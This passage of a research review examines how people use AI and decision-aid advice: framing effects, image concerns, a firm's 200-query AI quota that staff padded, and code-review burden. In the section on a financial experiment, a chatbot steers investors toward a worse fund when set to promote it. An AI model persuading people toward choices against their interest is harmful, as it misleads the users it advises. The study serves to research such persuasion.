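Here *a* is the increase in threat caused by unrequested help, and *b* is the change in willingness that goes with each extra point of threat. When the built-in AI offered help, *a* was 2.93 − 2.47 = 0.46. The published value of *b* in that study is −0.47, so the indirect effect is about −0.22. Willingness fell by 0.50 in total, so threat would account for a little under half of the fall.

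Random assignment to the stories makes *a* a reliable estimate of cause and effect. It doesn't do this for *b*, because nobody was assigned to feel more or less threatened. For example, participants who find AI assistants irritating may rate threat high and willingness low, which would make *b* negative even if removing the threat would not make anyone more willing. Harari and Amir say that a loss of autonomy or control may operate alongside threat. When several feelings rise together, a mediation analysis that includes only one of them can't show which is responsible.

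The method can also find an indirect effect when there is hardly any overall effect. People rated their likelihood of recommending the tool at 55.6 when the AI delivered a draft, compared with 58.7 when they had asked for help. That difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The indirect effect through threat was nevertheless statistically significant. Based on the published figures, it was about −3.5 points, which is larger than the whole difference.

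The same caution applies to Chancey and colleagues' finding that trust mediates the effect of an aid's errors on behaviour. A stronger test would change the intermediate variable directly. Researchers could, for example, affirm some participants' competence before the AI offers help and see whether the gap in willingness shrinks. Harari and Amir propose this for future research.

### Advice before or after one's own review

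An organisation that shows everyone the same advice still has to decide when to show it. In *Changing the means of managerial work*, Langer, König and Busch (2020) had 122 people, mostly students, choose a sales manager from six applicants in each of five rounds. Participants could listen to a one-minute recording from each applicant. One group saw an automated ranking first, another saw it after making an initial choice, which they could then change, and a third saw no ranking.

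People who saw the ranking afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions (an average of 5.99 out of 7, compared with 5.76 for those who saw it first and 5.72 for those who saw no ranking). Their confidence in their ability to select staff also rose more over the session, by 0.69 points, compared with 0.34 for those who saw the ranking first and 0.45 for those who saw none.

The ranking may have raised their confidence by confirming their choices. It always put the best applicants at the top, and it matched the initial choice in 84% of cases. A score that was often wrong, or that often differed from people's choices, might have lowered their confidence. Participants in Momsen and colleagues' study opened an aid more often when they had already made a first choice, and they too may have wanted to check their answers.

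Langer and colleagues expected people who saw the ranking first to feel less responsible for their decisions, but found no clear difference. They didn't save significant time either. These people averaged 442 seconds in the first round, compared with 423 for people with no ranking, so they probably still listened to the applicants. Decision quality did not differ reliably, but by the last two rounds almost everyone was choosing one of the best applicants.

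Recording a judgement before seeing the score might therefore make caseworkers more satisfied, though Spillner and colleagues found that it doesn't make them better at rejecting bad advice. The experiments on self-esteem give reasonable evidence that who initiates help and when it arrives affect how people feel about themselves and the help, but little evidence that these feelings change how people use advice.

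### Being seen to rely on AI

People may care more about what their boss will think than about what an aid implies about them. Almog (2026) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* with 450 freelancers hired through Upwork, an online labour market. The workers categorised images, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answers. A human resources evaluator would review their results, and 30% of the workers would be invited back at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

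Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and in 26.2% when the evaluator could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. That drop was more than half as large as the drop in switching, so most of the extra advice they turned down must have been right. When the evaluator could see their switching, they also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. All the workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the evaluator knew their good record on the platform did not remove the effect.

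To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose a quality to highlight in the public feedback on their profiles. When the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average, the share who chose to highlight confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. They seem to have worried that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of themselves.

People can have this worry even when their career prospects are not at stake. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an earlier online experiment with 220 people on a similar task, in which pay depended only on accuracy. Everyone had to join a short video call with a stranger at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half knew that the stranger would also compare their use of the AI with the average. This group switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less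 often than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower, although they had nothing to gain by impressing the stranger.

The freelancers had some reason to worry. When Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers, they marked people down for using the AI, even though their own pay depended only on the future accuracy of the worker they were paired with. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer. Prejudice may not be the only reason. Workers who switch often have probably made more mistakes at first, and a rater might take that as a sign that they will do worse next time. But Almog also cites a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which physicians judged imaginary colleagues who relied on generative AI to have weaker clinical skills, and experiments by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) that found penalties at work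 for people who use AI.

Both of Almog's experiments showed everyone the advice and varied only who would see their response. They are good evidence that visibility affects how far people follow advice, but do not show how it affects the decision to consult an optional aid. A rule that every caseworker must open the score would remove any stigma from opening it, but supervisors could still see how often each caseworker followed it. Caseworkers may follow the score too often if they fear blame for overruling it, or too seldom if they fear looking dependent on it. The effect of monitoring may therefore depend on whether supervisors pay more attention to overrides that go wrong or to how often each caseworker agrees with the score.

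## Framing: how the description of an aid changes the use of its advice

An agency that introduces a risk score can describe it to caseworkers as 80% accurate or 20% inaccurate, say who built it, and present its output as an order or a suggestion. Framing means describing the same aid or advice in different words, so that any change in behaviour comes from the description. If wording changes how far people follow a score, some apparent resistance to a requirement may be resistance to how the agency announced it.

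### Descriptions that should matter and descriptions that should not

Some descriptions ought to change how people use an aid, because they contain evidence about how good its advice is. Suppose a caseworker's estimate and the score are both right on average and their errors are unrelated. The weight of advice that makes the final estimate most accurate is then

weight = (own error)² ÷ [(own error)² + (score's error)²]

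where "error" means the typical distance from the truth. A caseworker who is usually out by 20 points, and learns that the score is usually out by 10, should give it a weight of 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 0.8, instead of the 0.5 that suits two equally good judges.

A description is informative if it gives people good reason to revise their estimate of the score's error, in general or for certain kinds of cases. Otherwise, a rational user would ignore it.

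| What the agency changes | Should it affect how far caseworkers follow the score? |
|---|---|
| States that the score is right in 80% of cases, having said nothing before | Yes |
| Says "wrong in 20% of cases" instead of "right in 80%" | No |
| Lists the records the score uses | Yes, because caseworkers can see what it leaves out |
| Makes the on-screen messages more polite | No |
| Says the score comes from an algorithm, or from experts | Only as far as the type of adviser predicts accuracy |
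| Discloses that the supplier earns more when the score recommends a visit | Yes |
| Shows a range of 55 to 85 instead of the single figure 70 | Yes |

People can therefore make two mistakes, reacting to wording that tells them nothing and ignoring wording that tells them something. Experiments have found both.

### Accuracy

In a signal-detection task, Lacson and colleagues found that people who were told their aid was 80% correct relied on it more than those who were told it was 20% incorrect, although both phrases describe the same accuracy. People may have taken the choice of phrase as a hint, since a manager who dwells on a tool's failures may well be warning staff about it. That inference is reasonable at work, but not when an experimenter has assigned the phrases at random.

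*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect. In a driving simulator, 30 people sat in an automated car that approached a foggy intersection and suggested braking or driving on. Before each of 16 drives, a message described the system by its chance of success or its chance of failure, for example "relatively high" success or "relatively low" failure. Participants followed about 76% of suggestions after the success messages and 77% after the failure messages. They also trusted the system slightly more after the failure messages (3.56 compared with 3.47 out of 5, p = .092), the opposite of what Lacson and colleagues' result would suggest.

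The drivers, however, did not much need the description, evidently because they could see for themselves whether a pedestrian was there. They followed 100%, 76% and 52% of the suggestions from systems that were right 100%, 75% and 50% of the time, respectively, and they chose correctly in 98% of drives. Wording can have more influence when people cannot check the advice, as is usually the case for a caseworker looking at a risk score.

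Telling people how accurate an aid is affects their use of its advice more dependably than rephrasing a figure they already know. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information in the utilization*, compared advice from human experts, from algorithms and from systems that combine the two. When people were told how accurate the sources were, they used all three more, and they used the more accurate sources most. They expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use advice from these systems more. An agency therefore has better evidence for publishing a score's accuracy than for advertising that an expert helps to produce it.

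Even a true accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose 10 of every 100 calls need a visit, and the aid correctly classifies 80% of the calls that need one and 80% of those that don't. It raises 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so an alarm is right only 31% of the time (8 ÷ 26). Its all-clears are right 97% of the time (72 ÷ 74). A caseworker who reads "80% correct" and applies it to every result will trust the alarms too much and the all-clears too little. Reporting separate figures for alarms and all-clears would be more useful and would not require changing the aid.

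### Background and tone

Operators can also learn why an aid fails. Bisantz and Seong, in *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000), studied how the cause of a failure affected trust in an aid and use of it, and found some support for their theory of what shapes both. Knowing the cause is useful if it helps people predict which advice will be wrong, which a general warning that the software "may contain errors" doesn't do. If a caseworker hears that the score is unreliable for families who have just moved to the area, because their records have not arrived, the caseworker can discount it for those families and rely on it for others.

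Telling people what an aid considers can help in the same way. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between ships. People followed the aid's advice more and performed better if they had learned beforehand which features of the situation it used.

Spain and Madhavan found that people trusted an aid less, and complied with it less, when it gave its advice rudely, even though manners have no bearing on whether advice is right. According to *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), earlier research found benefits from good etiquette especially in technology with human-like features. A brusque manner may therefore do more harm in a chatbot than in an aid that only displays a number.

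The tone of an aid's messages could matter more when its use is compulsory. Software that enforces a rule has to interrupt people, remind them and stop them from continuing, so it has more chances to seem rude than software they can choose whether to open. If caseworkers then reject the score more often, the agency may blame the requirement when the wording of the reminders is the cause. It could test this at little cost by keeping the requirement and rewriting the messages for half of its staff.

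### Human, expert or AI

Researchers have also given people the same advice but changed its stated source. Önkal and colleagues (2009) found that people forecasting share prices relied less on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on identical advice they thought came from a human expert. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) instead found that people gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's, although experienced professionals relied on it less than lay people did. Hou and Jung (2021) produced both results by changing only how they described the human and the algorithm, and found that people preferred whichever adviser seemed more competent.

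On this account, a label works as a clue to accuracy, but two experiments at Osaka University show that the clue can be unreliable. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, 2026) asked 311 students to look at charts of share prices and forecast each price 30 days ahead, for up to 20 points per forecast. Students could then bid between 0 and 10 points for advice before forecasting again. The computer drew a random price for the advice on each question, and students who had bid enough paid that price and saw the advice. Depending on the group, the advice came from a machine-learning algorithm, the average of 198 professional analysts, or the average of 233 students.

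| Source of advice | Average bid | Weight of advice among those who bought it | Change in score on questions with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | about 0.8 | +0.07 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | about 0.8 | +0.94 |
| Students | 3.02 | 0.57 | +1.21 |

The student participants bid most for the algorithm's forecasts, which were the worst advice. Those who got these forecasts improved by less than they did on questions without advice (0.50 points). Participants bid less for the student advisers' forecasts than for the analysts' and gave them less weight, although the two groups' advice was of similar quality.

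The three sources made different forecasts, so the weights may partly reflect the forecasts themselves. The bids are better evidence about framing, because participants made their first bids with only the description to go on, before seeing any advice or learning how well they had done. The students differed clearly from the other two sources, but the difference between the algorithm and the analysts could be due to chance (p = .095).

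Bidding for advice resembles choosing whether to open an optional aid, so the description affected both whether people saw the advice and how much weight they gave it. A bid of 5 buys advice on about half of the questions, and a bid of 3 on about 30%. If unseen advice is counted as having no weight, the average influence was roughly 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the algorithm, 0.34 for the analysts and 0.30 × 0.57 = 0.17 for the students. If everyone had to look at the advice, the description could affect only how much weight they gave it.

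The experiment's descriptions of the algorithm and the analysts were long and impressive, which might explain the high bids. Hanaki and colleagues tested this with another 201 people. Half read the full description, and the others saw only the words "algorithm" or "human expert". The details did not raise bids or reliance for either source. The average weight people gave the algorithm's advice was 0.59 with the full description and 0.62 without it. For the experts' advice, the weights were 0.77 and 0.71. This time people relied more on the experts than on the algorithm, perhaps because they now saw after every round how accurate the advice had been.

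In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), 87 students estimated what proportion of each of 30 news articles a human had written. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from another student and could revise their own. The two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate on average (0.721 and 0.719, where 1 is perfect), but students relied more on ChatGPT. Because the advice was not identical, the study does not isolate the effect of the label, but a difference in average accuracy is unlikely to explain the result.

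Fu and Hanaki later added advice from language experts. Students relied on the experts less than participants in the earlier ChatGPT sessions had relied on ChatGPT, but more than participants in the later ChatGPT sessions did. The researchers suspect that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text had changed in the meantime. If so, findings about the label "AI" can go out of date even when the experiments were sound, because people no longer associate the label with the same level of competence.

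Other recent results are also mixed. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people were more likely to take up advice labelled as AI than identical advice attributed to other people, whereas Zheng and colleagues (2025) found no general preference for AI in numerical estimates. An agency therefore can't assume that calling its score "AI" will make caseworkers more or less likely to follow it.

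### An adviser with an interest

A financial interest is a reason to doubt advice, so disclosing one should reduce its influence. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with an investment decision that had a correct answer. Each investor first chose how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, up to 100 units. They then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. Before growth, which was the same for both, an investor kept

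(amount − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee)

With 50 units a period, this is 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 for Fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 for Fund B. With 100 units, it is 89.2 for Fund A and 91.2 for Fund B. Fund A is therefore better below about 67 units a period and Fund B is better above that, whatever the market does.

Some investors chose a fund without advice. The others had to message an adviser at least once before choosing. A random draw decided which fund the adviser would promote. One group talked to a chatbot that the researchers introduced simply as an AI adviser. A second group talked to the same chatbot, but the researchers presented it as their bank's and told them that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. A third group talked to a human participant who they knew earned a commission.

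| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Human | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The neutrally described chatbot raised that share by 24 percentage points or lowered it by 29, depending on the advice it gave. Presenting it as the bank's chatbot made no significant difference.

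Investors had good reason to react to the bank's bonus. When the researchers asked the chatbot for its honest opinion, it picked the better fund 99% of the time. Suppose an investor with a 64% chance of being right prefers Fund A, and an honest chatbot with that record recommends Fund B. If their errors are unrelated, the odds in favour of Fund B are

(0.99 ÷ 0.01) × (0.36 ÷ 0.64) ≈ 56 to 1

and the investor should switch. If the chatbot promotes whichever fund earns a bonus, and that fund is equally likely to be good or bad, its recommendation says nothing about quality. Fund B then still has only a 36% chance of being better, and the investor should stay with Fund A unless the chatbot offers an argument they can check. Investors who knew about the bonus should have thought this second case more likely than the others did.

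The disclosure may still have given investors some protection. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the bank label runs from about 7 points fewer good choices to 9 points more. With about 300 investors in each cell of the table, the experiment rules out a disclosure effect large enough to cancel the chatbot's influence. The researchers ran the groups on different days, but adjusting for differences between participants changed little.

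The disclosure was also vague, because it did not specify which fund earned the bonus. Investors would have known when to be suspicious if it had read "Your bank earns more if you choose Fund A". Even a specific disclosure may not be enough, though. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2026) in which explicit labels on sponsored products did not significantly reduce a chatbot's ability to sell them.

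The human advisers had less influence than the bank's chatbot, but they wrote their own arguments, so the gap is not evidence that people trust the label "AI" more. Because the chatbot promoted good and bad funds about equally often, investors who had to consult it chose the better fund about 61% of the time overall, no more often than those with no adviser. An employer that requires staff to consult an outside company's chatbot takes on this risk, and a notice about the company's interests may do little to reduce it.

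### Estimates with and without doubt

Advice can also come with a statement that it might be wrong. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. Drivers used it for seven days, could ignore its schedule, and rated their trust in it each day. The researchers counted a driver as relying on the tool if they came back the next day and had not said they wanted to use it less. The last two columns adjust for how actual earnings compared with what the driver expected and what the tool estimated.

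| Display of estimated earnings | Trust before use (1–5) | Trust during use (1–5) | Reliance (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One figure for the week | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| One figure for each day | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| A range for the week | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| The same range with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

Drivers who saw a range of weekly earnings started with more trust than those who saw a single weekly figure, probably because the range gave them useful information. It ran from a bad week to a good one, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The researchers had expected ranges to reduce trust by making errors more visible.

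The last two rows come closest to a test of wording alone. One display stated what "you will earn", and the other what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average. The second, more cautious wording lowered trust by about 0.8 points, but reliance was, if anything, slightly higher (by 0.09, 95% confidence interval about −0.17 to 0.35). It was also more accurate, because both displays used other drivers' past earnings, while "you will earn" implied a personal forecast.

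These results are fragile. Each display had only about a dozen drivers, and 18 of the 51 did not finish the week. Drivers who dropped out were counted as not relying on the tool, even if they had just tired of the surveys. Comparing four displays in pairs also gives six chances of a false positive, and most of the significant p-values were between .02 and .05. The study still gives a reason not to judge a description by trust ratings, since the display with the lowest trust had nearly the highest reliance.

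### Order, recommendation or information

The agency could show its caseworkers "Order a visit", "We recommend a visit" or just "Risk score: 85". None of the experiments above compared these three wordings. Clamann's air traffic experiment compared suggestions with mandates, but the computer imposed the change in the mandate condition, so the conditions differed both in wording and in whether participants could refuse.

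The wording "Order a visit" could make caseworkers follow the advice less or more. It could provoke reactance, as the health magazine's advice about granola bars seems to have done even though it was only a recommendation. It could also be informative if the agency uses "order" only where the score has proved very accurate, in which case caseworkers should give those scores more weight. If the same word accompanies every score, caseworkers learn nothing from it about a particular family.

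A caseworker who sees only "Risk score: 85" has to work out what to do, which takes more effort. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, people follow advice too closely because they fear making a mistake after going against a recommendation. A score with no explicit recommendation might weaken that fear, unless everyone in the office knows that scores above 80 call for a visit.

Researchers could test these ideas by randomly assigning participants to one of the three wordings and, separately, to a penalty or no penalty for departing from the advice. Participants who read "order" but could freely ignore the advice would show the effect of the word, while those who read "recommend" but had to justify every departure would show the effect of the penalty.

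### Why wording cannot stand in for a sanction

The caseworker who feared an inquiry shows why the two effects differ. Expecting one lowered their cut-off for dismissing a call from a 20% risk of harm to 10%. If a call wrongly dismissed against the score leads to an inquiry only with probability *q*, and the costs are the same as before, the cut-off is

1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5*q*)

A caseworker who puts the risk at 15% therefore follows the score against their own judgement only if *q* is above one in three. Changing "recommend" to "order" on the screen alters that decision only if it changes the caseworker's belief about *q*, or if the caseworker dislikes the act of disobeying itself.

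Participants in a one-off online experiment know that nobody will hold an inquiry, so they have little reason to fear disobeying an "order". Some may still obey to please the experimenter, which would exaggerate the word's effect. An experiment on wording could therefore understate or overstate the effect of a real rule. It also leaves out what staff learn over time. Caseworkers see whether colleagues who overrule the score get into trouble, and they adjust their estimate of *q* regardless of the wording on the screen.

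The description shown with a score affects only people who open it, whereas a requirement can make a caseworker open a score they would otherwise have left closed. Managers' behavior also matters more to staff than the label. If an agency renames its compulsory score a "recommendation" but supervisors still question every departure from it, caseworkers will probably go on treating it as an order.

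## Usage records from firms that required staff to use AI

Some firms now impose rules about AI use that last for months and carry penalties, whereas such rules in online experiments last for minutes and nobody loses pay for ignoring them. These firms' software also records every use. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies such records from a large Chinese maker of medical devices, which it calls MedTech Corp. The records contain the text and time of every question staff typed into the firm's AI assistant between March and December 2025.

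The assistant is a chatbot that answers questions using the firm's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. It could help a salesperson prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. The firm opened it to about 5,000 non-production staff on 1 March, but only 14.8% tried it that month.

### A quota of 200 queries

On 31 March, the chief executive's office ordered each of these employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who fell short got a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated shortfalls.

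This was a form of required consultation, but the rule set how many times staff had to use the assistant and let them choose what to use it for. A caseworker who has to open a risk score 200 times a month could open it only on easy calls, or on closed cases on the last day of the month, whereas one who has to open it on every call must also open it on the difficult ones.

By the end of April, 46% of staff had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59% had. The order covered every branch at once, so Gong and colleagues have no comparison group and describe the rise without attributing it to the order. Some people would probably have tried the assistant anyway, but the share tripled in one month, so the order very likely caused much of the increase. Two-fifths of staff still had not asked a question after three months under the rule. In the average branch, only about a third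 of employees ever came within 20 queries of the target. Either the firm enforced the rule loosely or many people accepted the penalty.

Many of those who did use the assistant aimed for 200 queries a month. Among people who used it at all in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 and 95% submitted no more than 220. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7–8% for each of the last few workdays.

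Gong and colleagues also found that 31% of queries either exactly repeated a question the same person had asked that month or had nothing to do with work. One employee, for example, asked whether cooking fish in an air fryer destroys its omega-3. A language model classified each query as related to work or not, without access to its date or the target in force, and the classifications closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,000.

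The 31% figure could overstate padding, because some of the personal questions were probably sincere and people sometimes repeat a question to get a better answer. It could also understate padding, because reworded repeats were not counted as repeats and typing a single term from one's own field could count as work. The pattern fits the earlier cost model's prediction for when people can satisfy a rule without reading the advice.

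### Cutting the quota to 100

Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters lowered the target to 100 without checking what people were asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches treated the memo as binding, while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 kept the target of 200 all year.

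This confusion created a comparison that the original order had not allowed. Gong and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in branches that switched − change over the same months in branches still at 200

Suppose monthly queries per person fell by 35 in the branches that switched and by 6 in those that had not. The drop of 6 would reflect firm-wide changes, such as a holiday or fading interest, and the remaining 29 would be the effect of the lower target. This estimate is valid only if queries would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both sets of branches. Query trends had been similar before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier use of the assistant predicted when it would switch. In branches that had not switched, people's monthly queries still clustered around 200, so they evidently still considered the old target binding.

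| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower target | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about +1% to +15% |

The lower target reduced queries by 30% of the average, and about 90% of the reduction was in repeated or off-task queries. That share ranges from 73% to 97% in the paper's alternative analyses. The 73% estimate comes from the analysis that allows each branch its own trend over time, in which other queries also fell by more (8.7 a month). The lower target therefore mostly removed padding, but it may also have removed some useful queries. The most job-specific queries, such as those about a particular product and customer, increased by 11.5 a month.

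The small average change in other queries also combines opposite changes in two groups. Employees who had come close to 200 in at least one month cut these queries by about 20 a month, while everyone else increased them by about 14. Some of the first group's decrease may be regression to the mean, because people selected for having a high month tend to have lower months later. The queries they stopped making may also have been padding that looked like work.

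People who had tried the assistant before it was compulsory also used it less after the target fell. They submitted about 53 fewer queries a month, and 38 of the queries they dropped were repeated or off-task. A high quota can therefore make even willing users pad their numbers, and a firm that sees only the totals will mistake the extra queries for enthusiasm.

These results show only the effect of making a requirement milder. No branch abolished the quota, so nobody knows whether requiring 100 queries worked better than requiring none, or whether staff would have largely given up the assistant without a rule, as the emergency-room physicians did with their formula. MedTech could test this by dropping the quota in some branches and keeping it in others.

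The number of first-time users rose briefly when a branch switched to the lower target, perhaps because people who had not attempted 200 queries thought 100 was achievable, or because the announcement reminded them of the assistant.

### Higher sales with fewer queries

Gong and colleagues had performance figures only for sales staff, more than 500 people in eight branches. The staff's sales rose by about 7% when the target fell. The result holds when the researchers leave out any one branch, and it remains significant with a method designed for small numbers of branches. But the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 15%, so the true gain could be quite small.

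The published figures also do not explain how the gain could be so large. Sales staff submitted about 30 fewer queries a month. Even if each query took two minutes, that would save one hour, less than 1% of a month's work. In the same data, each repeated or off-task query was associated with about 0.025% lower sales, so removing 28 of them would correspond to a 0.7% gain, a tenth of the estimated gain.

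Gong and colleagues suggest that staff may also have used the assistant for more relevant work, or spent less time at the end of the month rushing to meet the quota instead of selling. The second explanation is plausible if customers tend to order then. Staff may also have worked harder because they resented the firm less, but the study did not measure morale. The study is better evidence that the lower target did not hurt sales than that other firms would gain 7%.

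### Why a count stops measuring reliance

When people can choose whether to consult an aid, how often they do so partly reflects how useful they find it. A quota removes much of this information. For example, if three employees have a genuine use for the assistant 30, 90 and 150 times a month, and each pads the total just enough to meet a quota above 150, their usage records will show the same total.

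| Genuine queries | Recorded with no quota | Recorded with a quota of 100 | Recorded with a quota of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 100 | 200 |
| 90 | 90 | 100 | 200 |
| 150 | 150 | 150 | 200 |

The firm cannot tell the three users apart with a quota of 200, but with a quota of 100 it can at least identify the heaviest user. MedTech's records fit this account, because 25% of active users exceeded the target by more than 10% when it was 100, compared with 5% when it was 200. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

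Even if no one pads their usage to meet the quota, a usage count measures how often staff consult the assistant, not whether they rely on its answers. Gong and colleagues did not measure trust and could not see whether anyone used the answers, so their study cannot show whether the quota made people more or less inclined to follow the assistant's advice.

Checking what staff ask the assistant would help a firm spot padding, but probably only until staff learned of the checks. They could then ask the assistant to write 200 different, work-related questions for them.

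People may also pad their usage when they have no personal quota. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by how many tokens they used. Tokens here are the fragments of text by which suppliers measure AI use, and are unrelated to token consultation. Some employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were running AI agents on unnecessary tasks to raise their totals. Fortune (2026) reported that several also worried that managers were watching the figures. Perceived voluntariness was therefore low, and this seems to have produced much the same behaviour as MedTech's fine. These anecdotes do not show how common the practice was.

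Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an October memo in which the company told engineers that token counts were a "deeply flawed" way to judge productivity, and that finding AI unhelpful for a task was not a failing. But in the same memo, Amazon told managers to compare their heaviest and lightest users and find out why the lightest used AI so little. Engineers who expect to be asked about low use still have a reason to raise their token counts.

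### Usage records without a quota

Firms may set quotas because their most productive people, or people in their most productive weeks, use AI more. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and compared each engineer's weeks with one another, adjusting for time spent coding. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for colleagues to approve) in weeks when they used the coding assistant most, and 39.4% more in weeks of moderate use, than in weeks when they did not use it.

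Engineers may use an assistant most in weeks when their tasks suit it, and adjusting for coding time does not remove that difference between weeks. A quota would add uses in the other weeks, when the assistant would help less. The 40.5% is therefore a poor guide to what a quota would achieve, even if the assistant caused all of it.

Other records suggest that the link between use and output is weak even when staff have no reason to inflate their use. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) compared token use with commits (saved code changes) for 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains, which had set no target for AI use. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (at the 90th percentile) used at least 39 times as many tokens as light users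 (at the 10th).

This is partly because engineers also used AI for research and planning, which commits do not record. A token count includes this work but does not distinguish it from abandoned attempts. JetBrains had 178 engineers with no recorded AI use. Before the study period, they had made, if anything, slightly more commits than the users (a median of 65 compared with 52, p = .08). A quota for AI use would have classed them all as failing, though some may have used AI tools that the company did not track.

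Voluntary use can also show where people want help. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where agents decided in each chat whether to use AI suggestions. They used them in 21.5% of chats. Newer agents and those with lower customer ratings tended to use them more. If Alibaba had required a minimum number of uses, its records might not have shown which agents found the suggestions worth using.

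### Requiring output instead of use

A firm can also set a target for what staff produce with AI and let them decide how much to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product) per person within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits, and developers chose when to start using them and how much.

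Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little of this increase came at the time of the order. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and the gain grew with use, reaching about 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, so He and colleagues cannot tell how much of it was due to AI. The average effect of using AI is also uncertain. Estimates range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and those from the two most cautious methods are not significant at the usual level.

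Developers can also game an output target, for example by splitting one change into several. When He and colleagues checked for this, they found that the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines and the share with ten lines or fewer had fallen from 31% to 22%. Developers worked about one extra day a month, too little to explain the increase. These checks are good evidence against splitting, but weaker evidence that the extra code was valuable, because AI can produce long code as easily as short code.

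Accepted code that AI wrote is a closer measure of reliance than a query, because the AI's output has become part of the result. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written with AI. MedTech's records contain no comparable measure, because a query could meet the quota even if nobody read the answer.

At the software company, the burden shifted to code reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

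Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but others may have resembled token consultation, with reviewers approving code they had barely looked at. The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that figure would miss defects that take months to appear. The target would not have revealed cursory reviews either, because a merged pull request counted the same whether a colleague had studied it or only clicked "approve".

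## Courts, child protection, hospitals and hiring: staff who must consult an aid but may depart from it

A usage quota lets staff choose which questions to put to an AI. Courts, child-protection agencies and hospitals more often have the aid give advice on every decision of a certain kind, so that a judge gets a risk level in every bail case or a doctor gets a warning with every risky prescription. Staff can still go against the advice, though sometimes only if they give a reason or get a supervisor's approval. Most of the tools studied in these settings are older and simpler than today's AI, and some are just checklists. But the records used in these studies cover months or years of professional work, and some show what later happened to the defendants, children or patients.

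### When an override helps

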